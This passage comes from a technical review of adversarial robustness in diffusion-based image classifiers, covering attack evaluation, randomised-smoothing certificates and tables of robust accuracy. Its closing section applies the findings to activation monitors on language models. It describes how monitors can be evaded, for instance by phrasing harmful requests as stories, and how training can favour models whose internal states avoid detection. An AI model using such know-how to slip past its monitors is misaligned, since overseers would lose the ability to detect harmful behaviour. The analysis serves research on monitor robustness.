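where each *f*ᵢ is the classifier with a different draw of noise. It helps only if the attack also has a suitable loss, as Tramèr and colleagues found with another of the thirteen defences.

The measured robustness of purification depends heavily on how it is attacked. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 71.29% at 8/255, which Chen and colleagues reduced to 44.53% by using exact gradients, averaging and larger steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two other re-tests, one that found 45.83% and one that found 16.8% after controlling the randomness. It also notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in such tests. A real attacker usually can't know the noise in advance, but a defence that relies on this secrecy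 offers a weaker kind of protection.

Chen and colleagues checked their own classifier for the same problem. Its gradients varied far less than those of purification, and averaging them over 5 or 10 draws did not strengthen the attack. The same attack reduced a differently trained version of the network to 0% accuracy, so it could break this type of classifier when there was a weakness to exploit.

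Attacking through the likelihood step exactly requires second derivatives, which take a lot of memory, so the exact attack was run only on a version with one step. It left 69.5% robust accuracy, while a common approximation, which treats the likelihood step as if it left the image unchanged, left 69.9%. The full version, with five steps, was tested only with the approximation, and the two attacks may not be equally strong over five steps.

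The computation required is another obstacle to independent tests. Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the size of diffusion defences makes it hard to evaluate them fully under strong attacks. Their faster classifier translates each image into one of several fixed patterns instead of comparing likelihoods.

### Certified robustness

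A certificate avoids the contest between attacks and defences, because it proves that no change within a given radius can alter the answer. The most widely used method is randomised smoothing. One adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. If that label's share is at least *p*₁ and every other label's share is at most *p*₂, the answer cannot change within a radius of

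R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ used earlier for the share of a bell curve below a value. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The proof works because a small shift of the input barely changes the cloud of noisy copies, so it holds for any classifier. Since the shares come from a sample, the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

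A diffusion classifier already averages over noise, so its robustness can be certified without randomised smoothing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) derived such a certificate in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, but the average radius was only 0.156. To get larger radii, they extended the classifier to label noisy images directly, then applied randomised smoothing. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images with a correct label and a certified radius of at least the given size.

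| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best ordinary network trained for noisy images | 71.0% | 52.4% |
| Diffusion model removes the noise, ordinary network classifies | 76.6% | 50.4% |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images | 82.2% | 54.5% |

At a radius of 1.0, the diffusion classifier's lead over the method in the second row shrank to less than a percentage point (38.2% against 37.4%). The diffusion classifier was at a disadvantage because it used 10,000 noisy copies per image while the others used 100,000, and a certificate based on fewer copies has to be more conservative.

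These certificates don't cover the attacks used to obtain the 75.67% figure. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74, well beyond any radius in the table. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly, alters each colour value by about one step out of 255. Certifying a single image also takes at least a hundred million predictions, because each of the 10,000 copies needs one for every combination of 1,000 noise levels and ten labels.

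### The generative form or the noise

The score-based likelihood classifier in the earlier table is the strongest evidence that being generative does not by itself make a classifier robust. It scores each label by its likelihood, computed along the flow, and its robust accuracy was 0%. The plain diffusion classifier, which averages prediction errors over random noise, kept 36% to 77% of its answers under attack, depending on the attack's norm. The two classifiers use different networks, so the random noise may not explain the whole gap.

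Noise alone does not make a classifier robust. Chen and colleagues trained their ten-label diffusion network with cross-entropy instead of the usual noise-prediction loss. It was 82.5% accurate on unaltered test images but 0% accurate under adversarial attack. They suggest that a network has to learn robust features to remove noise, and that cross-entropy doesn't require this.

Replacing the ordinary classifier with a generative one helped more after purification than after the likelihood step. It raised robust accuracy from 53.5% to 69.9% in one comparison after purification, but only from 71.7% to 75.7% after the likelihood step.

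The likelihood step depends heavily on randomness. When Chen and colleagues averaged each step over all noise levels instead of picking one at random, the ordinary classifier's robust accuracy dropped from 71.7% to 2.3%, even though the average direction of the steps is the same in both versions. They argue that the random version smooths out the small regions where attacks succeed, and they averaged gradients to rule out a hidden-gradient effect. An independent attacker could still reasonably start by examining this drop. The diffusion classifier kept 73.2% robust accuracy with the less random version, which is better evidence that the generative part contributes some robustness of its own.

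The results suggest that averaging over noise makes the classifier's answer change slowly as the input changes, and that generative training makes the answer accurate on noisy inputs. The certified results show that a developer could get part of this benefit by training an ordinary classifier on noisy inputs.

Recent work has moved towards using diffusion models during training. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 82.81% on CIFAR-10 at a larger bound of 0.05, but only after training the diffusion classifier on perturbed images with their true labels. The defender then has to anticipate the attack, which a diffusion classifier without this training avoids. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) builds classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features and reports good robustness without adversarial training during fine-tuning. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models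 for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses both the features and generated images to improve adversarial training, without adding computation when the classifier runs.

### From images to internal states

Attacks in published tests have defeated several kinds of activation monitors, so the problem extends beyond images. But results for images are weak evidence of how well a particular monitor would resist attack, because someone attacking a language model changes the input text rather than directly changing the activations the monitor reads.

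The attacker can reach only those internal states that some text produces, and can't adjust text in tiny steps along a gradient, which gives the defender some advantage. Outsiders also often lack the model's weights, whereas the attacks on images assumed full access.

Nothing limits how far an adversarial input may move the monitored model's internal state. For images, limiting the change in each pixel to 8/255 keeps it small enough that the true label stays the same, but researchers have no agreed equivalent for text. A paraphrase can change nearly every word of a request and keep its meaning, while adding "not" can reverse it. Robust accuracy at a fixed bound therefore has no direct counterpart for monitors.

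A certificate for states has the same limitation. For a linear probe, randomised smoothing gives a radius equal to the state's distance from the decision boundary, whatever the noise level, so the developer could calculate the radius without adding noise. But the certificate protects against rewording only if rewording moves the state by less than that distance, and the developer would have to measure how far the state moves.

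The off-manifold hypothesis also may not hold for every adversarial input. A string of random characters might well produce an unusual state that a density check would flag. But a harmful request written as a story, which Kramár and colleagues' probe often missed, is ordinary English. If it produces a state similar to those of harmless stories, a generative monitor could label it harmless and assign it a normal density.

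The feature-matching attack on VGG16 is the extreme case, but it may be harder to carry out on a language model. The altered image fooled both VGG16 and the classifier that read its features. But someone who wants help with a harmful task needs the language model to understand the request, so the model's states must contain that information somewhere. A monitor that uses more of the state may therefore have an advantage, if its score responds to that information among everything else the state contains.

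The monitored model can also change. In the image experiments, the network that produced the features stayed fixed while the attacker searched for inputs. But a developer may keep training a language model after fitting the monitor, and the monitor's outputs may influence that training, for example if the developer penalises flagged answers or discards versions that are flagged often. This favours models whose states do not trigger the monitor, whether or not their behaviour has improved. It can happen without an attacker, and no norm bound limits how far training can move the states.

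Even training unrelated to the monitor can shift the states and make the fitted densities out of date. A density check might reveal the shift, but it would not show whether the cause was harmless. The developer would need new, reliably labeled states to find out, and would then have to refit the monitor on them.
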